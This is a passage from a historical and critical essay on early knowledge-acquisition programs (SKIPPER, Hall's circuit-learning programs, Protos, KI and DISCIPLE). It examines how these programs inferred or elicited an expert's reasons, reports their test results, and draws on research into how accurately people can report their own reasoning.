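- A patient over 60 with no history of dizziness and a type A eardrum test has hearing loss from age.

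The air-conduction test appears only in the second rule, which the patient's age had already excluded, so the theory implies that the request was pointless. If the expert never asks for anything irrelevant, the theory must be missing something. Had the expert requested the test before learning the patient's age, the second rule would have explained the request, and SKIPPER would have detected no gap in the theory.

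Donoho and Wilkins use "rationality" for the assumption that the expert always has some reason for a request. Without any assumption, a program could explain any sequence by supposing that the expert asks at random. They then add a stronger assumption, that the expert picks one possible diagnosis, asks about it until the evidence is sufficient or rules it out, and only then turns to another. This assumption leaves the question about nausea unexplained too. Only the third rule uses nausea, and the answer was consistent with that rule, so an expert testing it should have asked about speech recognition next, but the expert asked about noise.

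A stronger assumption lets the program detect more gaps in its knowledge, but also makes it detect more gaps that do not exist. An audiologist may interrupt one line of thought to ask an easy question from another. SKIPPER would treat that as a sign of missing knowledge and invent some to fill the supposed gap.

To build a repair, SKIPPER takes the last unexplained request, because it has the most earlier answers for context. It uses those answers to exclude cases from a library, and the diagnoses of the remaining cases become the candidates. For the air-conduction test these are hearing loss from age, with or without possible Ménière's disease. The program then tries simple rules and improves them one condition at a time. One starting rule is that a mild loss by air conduction means hearing loss from age, and it is right for 36.8% of the training cases it covers. The program tries adding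 each of the earlier answers:

- "No history of nausea" raises accuracy to 37.5%.
- "No history of noise" raises it to 45.4%.
- "Over 60" raises it to 65.9%, so SKIPPER keeps this condition.

In the next round, "no history of noise" brings the figure to 92.6%. Adding nausea lowers it to 92.3%, so the program stops. The finished rule is that a patient over 60 with a mild loss by air conduction and no history of noise has hearing loss from age.

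The patient in the example had a normal result on the test, so this rule would not have applied to the case that prompted it. An expert could still ask about air conduction because a mild loss would have been informative. But the expert's steps show only that the test was relevant once the expert knew the earlier answers, not that a mild loss was the reason for asking. The rest of the rule was chosen using the library. Donoho and Wilkins acknowledge that the order of requests identifies one attribute that matters but gives little help in deciding which earlier answers belong with it.

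Compared with ODYSSEUS, SKIPPER found more places where the expert's knowledge exceeded its own and needed less from the expert, but it had no direct statement of what the expert was focusing on. Redmond's CELIA (1992), an apprentice that stored cases, found gaps in a related way, by predicting the expert's next action and treating a wrong prediction as a gap in its knowledge. CELIA could then take hints from a competent instructor or ask questions, whereas SKIPPER had only its library.

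### An expert whose reasons were on file

Donoho and Wilkins tested SKIPPER with a simulated expert that always followed the assumed strategy, so wrong assumptions about strategy could not explain a failure. They used 226 audiology cases with 69 attributes and 24 diagnoses. C4.5, a standard program that learns rules from examples, produced an initial theory from a training set, and SKIPPER refined that theory. The expert was another set of C4.5 rules, learned from all 226 cases, which requested attributes in the order that strategy required.

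With 5 training cases, accuracy on the remaining cases rose from 21.3% to 38.9%. It rose from 59.6% to 71.7% with 50 training cases and from 75.0% to 85.4% with 150. Across the eight training set sizes tested, the average gain over ten runs ranged from 7.7 to 18.5 percentage points.

These gains are probably larger than they would have been with a human expert. An artificial expert that follows the assumed strategy perfectly never triggers a false alarm by departing from it. C4.5 had also derived the expert's rules from all the cases, including those that Donoho and Wilkins held back for testing, so the order of the expert's requests gave SKIPPER some information about the test cases. A good audiologist's outside knowledge would not have been fitted to those cases.

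Each of the artificial expert's requests came from a particular rule, so the reason for each one was recorded. Donoho and Wilkins reported accuracy, but nobody compared SKIPPER's repairs with those rules. The comparison would have tested independent match without taking anyone's time, and it would have shown how often a repair that raised accuracy also recovered the rule behind the request.

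## Turning the unexplained part of an example into a new rule: Hall's programs, 1985 to 1988

ODYSSEUS had to search for the medical fact behind an unexplained question, because a question reveals little of what the physician knows. A circuit reveals more, because the designer has to draw any unfamiliar technique it uses. Robert Hall, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote programs that explained as much of a design as they could, removed that part, and turned the rest into a new rule. He began the work in his 1985 master's thesis. The programs received finished designs from a teacher, whereas a learning apprentice watches someone work.

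*Learning by Failing to Explain* (Hall 1988) introduces the idea with a circuit that adds numbers. The circuit matches a design already stored in the program except for one exclusive-or gate, which outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The designer has built this gate in an unfamiliar way. A program that learns only from complete explanations learns nothing from this adder, and one that stores the whole circuit as a new kind of adder gets a rule it will rarely use again.

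Hall wanted a program that would recognize the familiar parts of a circuit, such as the division into one slice per bit and the sum and carry within each slice. When it could not explain one small subcircuit, it would conjecture that the subcircuit was a way to build an exclusive-or that its theory lacked. The resulting rule would apply to any circuit that contains an exclusive-or. Hall compares the program to a student who can identify step five of a proof as the step he does not understand, and who is better off than a student who understands none of the proof.

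### An explanation made of design rules

Like LEAP's designers, Hall separated the knowledge that shows a circuit is correct from the knowledge of how to build one. LEAP's explanations were proofs that a circuit was correct, while Hall's were sequences of building rules that turned a high-level description of a circuit into the circuit the designer drew.

Each rule links a function to a structure that can sometimes implement it. Hall wanted rules that are useful in some contexts and wrong in others. For example, shifting a binary number left by one place doubles it, so a shift can replace a multiplier when one of the inputs is two, but not when it is three. Before applying a rule, the program had to ask a person whether the whole circuit would still compute the same function, because Hall had not automated this check.

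An explanation of this kind is a series of steps by which a designer could have arrived at the circuit. It is closer to the designer's thinking than a proof of correctness is, but different steps may lead to the same circuit, and the program uses whichever steps its search finds.

### Precedent analysis on a multiplexor

Hall's name for the basic method is precedent analysis. A precedent is a pair of circuits with the same overall function, one a high-level description and the other a particular implementation. His worked example has inputs a, b, c and K, and "delay" means a delay of one clock cycle:

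- High-level circuit: delay(MUX(K, 0, delay(XOR(XOR(a, b), c))))
- Low-level circuit: delay(AND(K, XOR(delay(XOR(a, b)), delay(c))))

XOR is exclusive-or. MUX is a multiplexor, a switch that here outputs 0 when K is false and the other signal when K is true. The program starts with four rules: a multiplexor can be built from AND, OR and NOT gates; AND with 0 always gives 0; OR with 0 acts as a buffer (it passes the other signal on unchanged); and a plain wire can replace a buffer.

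The analysis then runs as follows:

1. **Match from the outside in.** The program pairs the inputs and outputs of the two circuits and works inward. Both circuits compute XOR(a, b), so it pairs those gates. Both end in a delay, so it pairs the delays and the signals that enter them.
2. **Derive what it can.** The program tries sequences of up to four rules, looking for one that extends the match. It expands the multiplexor into OR(AND(K, s), AND(0, NOT(K))), where s is the signal being switched. The second AND becomes 0, the OR becomes a buffer, and the buffer becomes a wire. This leaves AND(K, s), which matches the AND gate in the low-level circuit.
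3. **Prune.** No more rules apply, so the program removes everything it has matched. With x standing for XOR(a, b), what remains is delay(XOR(x, c)) in the high-level circuit and XOR(delay(x), delay(c)) in the low-level one.
4. **Conjecture.** The two remainders take the same inputs and supply the same signal to the rest of the circuit, so the program conjectures that they do the same job. One side of every rule must be a single functional block, and neither remainder is one. The program therefore invents a block, f, and adds two rules, one that implements f(x, c) as delay(XOR(x, c)) and one that implements it as XOR(delay(x), delay(c)).

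In the adder, the program would not need to invent a block, because the unexplained part of the high-level description is already a single exclusive-or.

The conjecture, which the program learned from one example, is correct. Delaying two signals and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then delaying the output. The same is true of AND, OR and any other gate without memory. A designer who knows that delays can move across gates would apply the idea to all of them, but the program would need a new example for each.

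Hall's program makes up a new name for each block it invents, even though the teacher or the program may already have another name for the same function. The program can't do the analysis needed to recognize that two blocks do the same job, so a later example that implements the same function may add a separate block with no link to f.

### When an example contains several new techniques

If a designer uses two unfamiliar techniques in one circuit, the unexplained part may contain both, and the program is unlikely to meet that combination again. According to Danyluk, Hall's 1986 version requires that the theory lack at most one rule for an example. She criticized the method for needing a nearly complete theory and specially tailored examples, though she saw an advantage in the tailoring because it limits how many new rules the program can propose.

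Hall's way of handling larger gaps was rule reanalysis. Whenever the program learns a rule, it goes back to the rules it learned earlier and analyzes them as if they were new precedents. He illustrates this with four unknown techniques, which can be labeled P, Q, R and S, and three precedents:

- Precedent 1 uses P, Q and R.
- Precedent 2 uses Q and S.
- Precedent 3 uses all four.

The program starts with no rules, so it stores precedents 1 and 2 each as a single rule. The rule from precedent 1 then explains all of precedent 3 except S. Without reanalysis, the program isolates only S, one of the four techniques. With reanalysis, it uses S to break up the rule from precedent 2, which isolates Q, and then uses Q to break up the rule from precedent 1. P and R stay joined in one rule because they always appear together in these examples. Reanalysis gives the program more general rules whatever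 order the three precedents come in.

The order of the precedents still affects which rules the program gets. Suppose precedent 1 uses P and S instead. If the program sees the precedents in the order 2, 3, 1, it ends with P and R joined, but in the order 1, 3, 2, it ends with Q and R joined. It credits the designer with different techniques because it keeps only the part of each precedent that it could not explain at the time. Hall estimates that keeping the whole precedent as well would at least double the processing.

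A teacher can prevent the problem by introducing one new technique at a time. VanLehn's program SIERRA, a model of how children learn subtraction, assumed that each lesson adds one new subprocedure and that the teacher writes out every intermediate step, such as borrowing. Hall points out that this makes learning easier but requires the teacher to know a lot about what the learner already knows. An expert doing ordinary work has no reason to arrange designs for an observer's benefit. Hall mentions learning apprentices as a good use for reanalysis, because people enter examples slowly, which gives the computer time to reexamine old ones.

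### What the programs learned

Hall ran about 20 tests of precedent analysis on circuits, mostly with a set of 18 rules for adders, multiplexors, gates and constants. He tested rule reanalysis less. In one of those tests, the program started with no rules and learned how to build NOT, AND and OR gates from transistors, using three precedents that each had three to six logic gates. This result partly answers Danyluk's objection that the theory must be nearly complete, although Hall chose the three precedents.

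The most complex case in which the program learned a rule was a circuit that adds one to a two-bit number and delays the carry by a clock cycle. The designer's version built the delay from two inverters and two pass gates, which are switches that a clock signal opens and closes. After a derivation of nine steps, the program had explained everything except these four parts, and Hall reports that it conjectured the rule

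delay(x) = NOT(PG(NOT(PG(x, clock 1)), clock 2)),

where PG is a pass gate.

LEAP would have had to reject a charge-storing circuit like this one if its theory left out capacitance. Hall's program could learn the circuit because it did not need an explanation of why the bit persists. But it depended on the teacher to supply only correct designs, and it would have made a rule just as easily from a delay circuit that lost its bit.

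The program could find this rule only after Hall had it explain four easier equivalences, such as that exclusive-or with 0 leaves a signal unchanged, and store each as a single step. Without these shortcuts, looking six steps ahead was not enough to explain the simpler version without the delay. Looking eight steps ahead would have produced a complete explanation of 41 steps, but only after the program had examined more than 10,000 intermediate circuits over more than 12 hours. With the shortcuts, it explained the whole circuit after examining 19 intermediate circuits.

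In another test, the program failed to explain a circuit only because its search was too short. When it searched two steps ahead, it proposed a new rule that a NOR gate followed by an inverter is an OR gate. Its existing rules implied this in three steps: expand the NOR into an OR and an inverter, replace the two inverters with a buffer, and replace the buffer with a wire. When it searched three steps ahead, it explained the entire example and learned no new rule.

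Hall's method cannot distinguish an incomplete theory, which lacks the knowledge needed to explain part of a design, from an intractable one, with which the program could have found the explanation given more time. In the second case, the new rule is unnecessary. This does little harm in design, because the rule is true and may serve as a shortcut, though every extra rule also gives the search more to try. It is a greater problem in learning from an expert, because the method cannot show whether the unexplained part reflects expert knowledge that the program lacks.

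Hall also adapted the program to simple gear mechanisms. It started with a rule for the sprocket and chain, and a precedent combined a sprocket and chain with two meshed gears. The program explained the chain, removed it, and conjectured that two gears of those particular sizes multiply the speed by a particular number, which is negative because the second shaft turns the other way. Precedent analysis could not turn these numbers into a formula, so the program had to collect other conjectures with the same two-gear structure and pass them to a separate routine, which found how the gears' sizes determine the speed.

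### Where the boundary of a new rule falls

Precedent analysis preserves more of the expert's work than ODYSSEUS's repairs did, because the new structure in Hall's rules comes directly from the designer's drawing. The program determines only where that structure begins and ends.

Matching from the outside in can put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the designer has used unfamiliar buffers at the inputs and outputs of an otherwise ordinary circuit. Only the buffers are new, but the program cannot get past them to the familiar parts inside, so it conjectures that the entire circuit is one new rule.

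The program can also pair parts that do not correspond. In Hall's example, one circuit computes f(x, y) AND NOT 0, and the other computes x AND NOT y. The sensible lesson is that f(x, y) can be built as x AND NOT y. But both circuits end in an AND-NOT gate, so the program pairs these gates and then their inputs, f(x, y) with x and 0 with y. It conjectures that a designer may sometimes replace 0 with y while also replacing f(x, y) with x. Hall concedes that no designer would use this rule. The rule cannot produce a faulty circuit, because each use must still pass the equivalence check, but it adds clutter and leads to strange derivations. Hall did not measure how often the program makes such conjectures.

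Even when the boundary is right, the reason for the designer's choice may lie outside it. Hall made up the multiplexor circuit to illustrate the method, but a real designer could have a good reason to move the delay. A clock cycle has to be long enough for the slowest chain of gates between two delays. In the high-level circuit, that chain can be two exclusive-or gates in a row. Putting the delay between them leaves an exclusive-or gate and an AND gate as the slowest chain, which would usually allow a faster clock.

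The first exclusive-or and the AND gate make the move worthwhile, but the program removed both because it had already explained them. It kept only a choice between two ways to implement f. On that basis, the designer's version looks worse because it needs two delays instead of one. The method can therefore keep a designer's choice while discarding the evidence of why the designer made it.

Hall did not try the programs on designs from working experts, so nobody could compare the learned rules with a designer's own account of the techniques. The closest he came to such a test was his example with four techniques, where he knew the right answer in advance. The program isolated two of them and left the other two joined. A designer could have corrected boundaries like these by marking the new part of the drawing, but Hall's programs asked people only whether two circuits were equivalent.

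## Asking the teacher to explain: Protos in clinical audiology, 1987 to 1991

Protos, which Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter developed at the University of Texas in the late 1980s, relied on its teacher far more than Hall's programs did. When it could not explain an expert's diagnosis, it prompted the teacher to explain how the patient's features related to that diagnosis and added the answers to its domain theory.

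The expert's action that Protos had to explain was a diagnosis: given a finished list of test results and medical history, the expert named a hearing disorder. The name alone revealed much less of the expert's reasoning than the series of questions ODYSSEUS could follow as a physician worked toward a conclusion, so Protos depended heavily on what the expert said afterward.

LEAP required a theory complete enough to explain every solution and strong enough to prove it correct. In *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases*, Bareiss, Porter and Murray (1989) argue that nobody can formalize most subjects of interest, including medicine, to that standard, so a program might need to ask its teacher for explanations. Protos could start with almost no theory and build a weak one from its teacher's answers.

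### Diagnosis by comparison with earlier patients

Protos represented each disorder as a category, a collection of past patients with that diagnosis, instead of using a general definition. Each patient it kept was an exemplar, and it diagnosed a new patient by finding an exemplar that was similar enough.

To avoid comparing each new patient with every exemplar, Protos kept several kinds of index. Delgado and Tijerino, in *Knowledge Representation and Acquisition for 3-D shape Ontologies*, describe them in the course of adapting Protos to recognize shapes:

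- A reminding links a feature to a category it suggests. Its strength estimates the probability of the category given the feature.
- A censor is a negative reminding, which links a feature to a category it tends to rule out.
- A prototypicality rating measures how typical an exemplar is of its category. It rises each time the exemplar helps to diagnose a new patient correctly.
- A difference link connects two similar exemplars and records the features that distinguish them.

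Protos first combined the remindings from all the new patient's features into a ranked list of possible diagnoses. It then compared the patient with the most prototypical exemplars of the strongest candidates. If the teacher had said that mild and moderate hearing loss were sometimes interchangeable in noise damage, a patient with a mild loss could match an exemplar with a moderate one. Protos rated each match by the quality of these explanations and the importance of any unmatched features. It also followed difference links to look for a closer exemplar. It showed the teacher strong matches and dropped weak ones. If it ran out of candidates, it reported that it could not classify the patient.

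Explanations in Protos were chains of plausible relations, such as "fur is consistent with mammal which has specialization dog". Protos had no equivalent of LEAP's verification for such chains, and it used any link the teacher supplied.

### What Protos asked after each kind of failure

Bareiss and Porter gave Protos a different set of questions for each way a diagnosis could go wrong.

| What went wrong | What Protos asked | What the program changed |
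|---|---|---|
| It found no adequate match | What the diagnosis was, and how each feature it could not explain related to it | It added the links to its theory, created remindings from them and stored the patient as an exemplar |
| It proposed a wrong diagnosis | Whether the match was sound, whether any unmatched features ruled the diagnosis out, and what other features would distinguish the patients | It weakened or removed remindings it could no longer justify and added a difference link |
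| It proposed the right diagnosis but could not match every feature | Whether the leftover features of the two patients were equivalent | It added the equivalences and raised the exemplar's prototypicality |

Protos checked whether a reminding was still justified by trying to rebuild the explanation it had come from. If the teacher's later answers had changed the theory so that this was no longer possible, Protos weakened or removed the reminding.

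If the teacher could not explain how the leftover features corresponded, Protos stored the patient's whole case as a new exemplar. It kept the teacher's diagnosis for later comparisons without inventing a reason for it.

### One patient, early in training

Bareiss and colleagues give a full example from a session with an expert in audiology, the study of hearing. Most of the patient's eleven recorded features were normal. The exceptions included a mild sensorineural loss (originating in the inner ear or the hearing nerve), a history of noise exposure, and a notch at 4k (a dip in hearing at about 4,000 hertz that is typical of noise damage).

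Protos had processed few cases at this point, and its remindings pointed most strongly to a normal ear. It compared the patient with its most prototypical exemplar of a normal ear, and all eight of that exemplar's features matched. Only the patient's notch, mild loss and noise were unmatched. Protos asked whether "normal ear" was the correct classification, and the teacher said no.

The program then looked for the source of its mistake. It rebuilt the explanations behind the remindings that had suggested a normal ear and found them all still valid. It asked whether any of the three unmatched features were incompatible with a normal ear, and the teacher replied, "All are." It asked whether the stored patient had other features that would distinguish it from the new one, and he named none.

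Protos next tried its other candidate, hearing loss from age, but found no exemplar close enough to show the teacher. It reported that it could not classify the patient and asked for the diagnosis, which was "cochlear noise", or damage to the inner ear from noise. When it asked how the patient's features were relevant, the teacher answered that a notch at 4k "is usually caused by" cochlear noise and that a history of noise "is required by" it. Protos stored the patient as its first exemplar of the disorder. It also added a difference link to the normal ear it had wrongly matched, listing the three features left over.

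Without these questions, Protos would have had only a correct label and a list of eleven features, eight of them shared with a healthy ear. The teacher's answers showed which features mattered and how they were linked to the label. ODYSSEUS had to generate a possible link of this kind and check it against a library of cases.

One answer was probably too strong, however. A notch and a sensorineural loss are signs of damage, but a person with a history of heavy noise exposure can still hear normally. The teacher may have meant that the three features together ruled out a normal ear, but Protos had asked whether any of them were incompatible with it, so his answer applied to each one separately.

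### What the teacher could say

The teacher had to answer in a language that Bareiss had designed. It had a fixed set of relations, such as "causes", "co-occurs with" and "has part", and qualifiers such as "usually", "sometimes" and "occasionally". The teacher supplied the medical terms and could limit an answer to one disorder by starting it with, for example, "if the category is cochlear noise".

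This language let Protos calculate how plausible an explanation was from its relation and qualifier, then convert that plausibility into the strength of a reminding. The teacher never had to give a number, which would have been hard to do consistently for dozens of features.

The conversion could change what the teacher meant. From his answer that cochlear noise requires a history of noise, Protos inferred that a history of noise was highly predictive of cochlear noise. But he had said that everyone with noise damage has been exposed to noise, which does not imply that most people exposed to noise have noise damage. Protos later had a separate category for loss caused by both age and noise, and a history of noise is just as relevant to that category. Such an error does limited damage, because a reminding only suggests a diagnosis and Protos still had to find a matching exemplar. However,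 the reversed inference would be in the program's memory, with the teacher's answer as its source.

Delgado and Tijerino found another distortion when they taught Protos about houses. The program could attach each new reminding to only one category. If the teacher explained that a prism suggests a roof, which is part of a house, Protos asked him to choose between the two. If he chose roof and later showed it a prism on top of a cube, Protos would list roof as a candidate but not house. Delgado and Tijerino report that the one-category limit caused many errors, and they changed the program so that it also gave house a weaker reminding.

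Their version stored each answer as a relation, along with the teacher's name and a comment in ordinary English. In one entry, the relation is that a roof "sometimes is inferred from" a prism, but the comment is that a prism always suggests a roof because of its form. The relation omits the reason and has "sometimes" where the comment has "always". The program used the relations for matching and indexing, so the comments had no effect on what it did, but they left a record that a person could check.

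Protos also had a limited vocabulary for describing patients. Reich (1991), in *Book Review*, points out that the original Protos treated every feature as a separate name with no order or scale. A mild loss above 2,000 hertz and a mild loss above 3,000 hertz were two different features. An audiologist knows that they overlap, but Protos had to learn this from the teacher, one pair at a time.

### The same patient after 175 cases

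Bareiss and colleagues presented the same patient again to a copy of Protos that had seen 175 cases but not this one. Its strongest candidates were now loss from age and noise together and loss from noise alone. It found no good match for the combined diagnosis. For noise alone, it found an exemplar with eight identical features and three that differed:

- The new patient had a mild loss and the exemplar a moderate one. Protos already had an explanation from the teacher that these were sometimes interchangeable in this disorder.
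- The new patient had a feature called "notch_at_4k" and the exemplar one called "notch_4k". Protos asked, and the teacher said the two were the same by definition.
- One of the acoustic reflexes, in which a muscle in the middle ear tightens in response to loud sound, was normal in the new patient and elevated in the exemplar. The teacher said that these results were sometimes interchangeable if the disorder was cochlear noise.

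The diagnosis was correct, so Protos raised the exemplar's prototypicality. It did not store the new patient's case, since any similar patient would match the existing exemplar equally well.

Early on, the teacher made the diagnosis and, when asked, explained how the features supported it. By this stage, Protos proposed both the diagnosis and the comparison behind it, and asked the teacher to help complete the comparison. He had no reason to be thinking of that stored patient when he recognized noise damage. His answer about the acoustic reflex is useful for diagnosis because it shows that the difference did not count against Protos's match, but it concerned the program's reasoning and does not reveal his own.

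Protos asked the teacher open questions when it had no explanation of its own, but it showed him any explanation it did have first. This also made it harder to test whether his reasons independently matched the program's. If he had explained each diagnosis before Protos showed its match, the researchers would have had both accounts. That would have taken more of his time, though, and Protos was supposed to save him time as it improved.

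### The test on hearing disorders

Craig Wier, a professor, was the domain expert who taught Protos for the main test. James Jerger of Baylor College of Medicine provided the cases from the files of a large clinic. Protos trained on 200 patients, roughly the number an audiologist sees in graduate school, and then diagnosed 26 new ones.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 26 |
| Diagnoses represented | 24 | 6 |
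| Average features per patient | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Correct diagnoses | 82% | 100% |
| Matches discussed with the teacher, per patient | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The 82% excludes the 24 training patients whose diagnosis was new to Protos, since the program could not name a disorder it had never encountered. Counting them as errors would lower the figure to about 72%. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring how well the program recognizes known disorders, but a clinic would also care about patients with disorders the program had not seen.

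The test score was perfect, at 26 correct answers out of 26, but the true error rate could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also covered only a quarter of the diagnoses and did not include the most common one in training.

Reich asked why. In *A Reply to Reich's Book Review of Exemplar-Based Knowledge Acquisition*, Bareiss (1991) wrote that the expert had taken the cases from the clinic in the order patients came for treatment, and that the common diagnosis happened not to occur among the test patients. The 1989 paper had called both the training and test sets random, but the reply called the selection pseudo-random. Taking patients in order of arrival is a realistic way to train a diagnostic program, and nothing suggests that the expert picked easy cases. But he chose both sets, and the researchers relied on his judgment of what would make a convincing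 experiment.

One reason Bareiss gave for choosing audiology was that human subjects were available for a comparative study. Such a comparison can show whether Protos diagnoses as well as people do, but not whether it does so for the same reasons. Two clinicians can both diagnose noise damage, one because of a notch in the audiogram and the other because the patient worked in a sawmill.

The accuracy figures also do not show how much the teacher's explanations contributed. Protos kept 120 of the 200 training patients, and a program that stored the same patients and compared only their features might have done well too. The closest available comparison is with Donoho and Wilkins, who used C4.5 to learn rules without a teacher. Their audiology data has the same number of cases and diagnoses as the Protos data, so the patients are almost certainly the same. With 150 training cases, the C4.5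 rules were right about 75% of the time. That is much lower than Protos's accuracy, but C4.5 had fewer training cases and a wider range of disorders to diagnose. A fair test would run Protos on the same training and test patients with and without the teacher's explanations.

Bareiss and colleagues show that the teacher's role changed. His early explanations mostly linked features to diagnoses, and his later ones mostly concerned which features were equivalent. It is less clear that his workload fell. Protos discussed 1.7 matches per patient with him over the first 50 patients and 1.9 over the last 50. Bareiss and colleagues see growing autonomy in these figures because the discussed matches fell from 3.7% to 1.6% of all the exemplars Protos could have proposed. But the teacher's workload depended on the number of matches, which stayed between 1.5 and 1.9 per patient throughout training and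 was 1.1 in the test.

### What one answer could do to the rest of the theory

Reich mainly criticized Protos for being tested on a single subject and for the amount of computing that such a flexible language might require. He also mentioned that Protos could not assess the consequences of its refinements. When the teacher stated that two features were equivalent, the program added the statement without checking how it would affect other patients. Bareiss and colleagues had acknowledged this two years earlier. They called Protos a "lazy evaluator" because some consequences of a new answer showed up when the program next made a mistake and others went undetected.

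A teacher might say that normal and elevated acoustic reflexes are interchangeable but forget to limit this to noise damage. Protos can then use the answer when it compares patients with disorders in which the acoustic reflex is the best clue. If this leads to a wrong diagnosis, the program will ask about the match, and the teacher can correct the mistake. If the diagnosis happens to be right, the faulty reasoning goes unnoticed. Only a wrong diagnosis or an incomplete match alerts the program to a problem, and an overly broad answer makes matches look more complete.

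In his reply, Bareiss wrote that explanation was the component of Protos "with which we are least satisfied". He had designed it for simple inferences that related features to categories and to each other. He expected that as the domain theory grew large, the computation would become too slow and the theory hard to keep consistent. Reich had raised similar concerns about expanding the language. Neither asked whether the teacher's explanations were the reasons he had actually used, though Reich did suggest having an audiology expert assess what Protos had stored.

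Bareiss pointed to Ken Murray's research on a program called KI, which was meant to check new information against its existing knowledge and ask follow-up questions. Bareiss and colleagues describe an example from botany. A knowledge engineer, the person who enters the knowledge, tells KI that some seeds have no endosperm, the tissue that feeds the plant embryo. KI predicts that these embryos will starve, but the engineer says that they survive. KI traces its prediction to its weakest premise, that an embryo with no known source of food has no source at all, and withdraws that premise. It then searches for another source, finds that seedlings use photosynthesis, and asks whether the embryo does too. The engineer agrees, adding that some shoots emerge during germination and start to make food from light.

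KI detected the conflict as soon as the new fact arrived, which Protos could not do. But its follow-up question suggested an answer, and the engineer accepted it. Photosynthesis does feed the young plant once its shoot is in the light, but it is not the main reason that an embryo without endosperm survives before then. In peas and beans, the embryo absorbs the endosperm while the seed is developing and stores the food in its seed leaves. KI and the engineer resolved the contradiction without mentioning this stored food. DISCIPLE, another program of the period, relied much more heavily on proposed reasons and asked its user to answer yes or no.

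### Whether the teacher's reason was the real one

Protos relied on experts being able to explain what supported their diagnoses. Explaining was harder than usual in the audiology test because Wier was teaching from another clinic's files. If a file came with a diagnosis, he could explain why the findings supported it, but he could not know what the clinician who made it had been thinking.

Experts may not have full access to the causes of their own decisions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered,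 nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their behavior often rely on general theories of what would be a good reason for it, with little direct knowledge of what caused it.

The experiment does not prove that the shoppers' reasons were false. A shopper who said that the last pair felt finer may have been reporting a real impression, which the order of inspection had helped to create. The shoppers also had no real difference to detect, whereas an audiologist looking at a notch at 4,000 hertz does. But the audiologist, like the shoppers, may take a reason from a general theory. An expert's theory of hearing disorders is very good, so the reason will usually be medically correct. It can still be a substitute reason, and it is harder to recognize as one because it is correct.

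Other research has compared the reasons people give with the judgments they make. Participants judge many cases described by the same features, and the researcher calculates from the judgments how much weight each feature had. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971, including work with stockbrokers, and found that people consistently overestimated how much they relied on minor features and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

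Protos could encourage this error because it asked about the relevance of every feature it could not explain, and the first patient with noise damage had eleven features. A teacher who had recognized the disorder from the notch and the noise exposure would still have to find something to say about normal speech recognition. His answers would be reasonable, and Protos would use them to estimate how important each feature was to the diagnosis.

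Calculated weights are also imperfect evidence of a person's reasoning. A clinician may always check six findings even though two of them settle nearly every case, and the weights will then make it look as if the clinician ignored the other four. People may also know more about their own judgment than they can put into words. Reilly and Doherty reported in 1989 that many people who could not state their weights accurately could still pick out their own set from among several others. Choosing between rival accounts in this way shows more than accepting an account does, and Protos never gave its teacher that kind of choice.

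Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the skeptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how a researcher asks for it. People can say what they are attending to while they work, or immediately afterward, because the information is still in memory. When people are asked why they did something, they often have to infer the answer because they never attended to the information. So the failures that Nisbett and Wilson described do not show that every report is unreliable.

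Evidence on thinking aloud supports part of this argument. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while they worked with people who did the same task in silence. Simply saying their thoughts aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they performed (a correlation of −0.03). When researchers asked them to describe or explain what they were doing, their performance changed, generally for the better. These results do not show that what people say is complete, and much of an expert's recognition may happen too quickly to leave anything to report.

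By these standards, Protos asked its questions in an unfavorable way, because it requested explanations rather than thoughts and did so after the diagnosis. In the later sessions, it also showed the teacher its own comparison before asking. A better record of intent would have come from an audiologist who talked while reading a new patient's results, before any diagnosis or match appeared on the screen. Researchers could then have checked whether the features he mentioned were the ones Protos treated as important. But they would have had to translate his remarks into relations, a task Protos left to the teacher.

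Asking was still the most direct way to learn medical links the program could not have worked out, such as the one between a notch and noise damage. An answer in the teacher's own terms also preserves more than a repair the program invented, even if he reconstructed the answer afterward. The fixed language weakened the answers by reducing each one to a relation and a qualifier, and by turning statements about what a disorder requires into statements about what a finding predicts. Neither the questions nor the accuracy test could separate the reasons that had led to a diagnosis from those that only supported it. Protos might have learned more about the difference by asking which findings would have changed the teacher's mind if they had been normal.

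## Proposing reasons and testing them on similar problems: DISCIPLE and reasoning by analogy, 1987 to 1990

Protos asked its teacher open questions and built a theory from the answers, whereas DISCIPLE, a learning apprentice by Yves Kodratoff and Gheorghe Tecuci, proposed explanations itself. When it could not prove that an expert's solution was right, it searched its knowledge for facts that might justify the solution and asked the expert to accept or reject each one. It then made up similar problems, solved them in the same way, and asked the expert to judge the results.

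DISCIPLE proposed reasons itself, which saved the expert from composing explanations. But because the expert only had to agree, DISCIPLE was more likely to end up with a reason that wasn't the expert's own. It relied on the similar problems it made up to catch what the first round of questions missed.

### Choosing a method for each example

DISCIPLE combined a learning program with an empty expert system, and both used the same knowledge base. The expert worked through problems with the system, and whenever the expert supplied a step, the learning program tried to turn it into a rule.

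The method depended on how much the program knew about that one step. Tecuci and Kodratoff (1989), in *Multi-Strategy Learning in Nonhomongeneous Domain Theories*, start from the observation that a domain theory is usually better in some places than in others. A theory of manufacturing might contain full rules for what drilling does to a part and only a few scattered facts about glue. So DISCIPLE did not have to treat the whole theory as good or bad:

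- With a complete theory of the example, it proved the solution correct and generalized the proof, as LEAP did.
- With a weak theory, it combined explanation, analogy and comparison of examples to get a rule it did not have before.
- With an incomplete theory, it mixed the two approaches.

LEAP learned nothing when a proof failed, whereas DISCIPLE moved to a method that did not need one.

### The ring, the chassis and the glue

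The main example comes from loudspeaker manufacturing, to which Kodratoff and Tecuci (1987), in *DISCIPLE-1*, applied their first prototype. The problem is to attach a ring to a chassis assembly. The expert's solution is to apply mowicoll, an adhesive, to the ring and press the ring onto the assembly.

To prove that this works, the program would need rules about the effects of actions, such as coating a surface with glue or pressing two coated parts together. Under a weak theory, it has only a network of facts about objects, including which adhesives stick to which parts.

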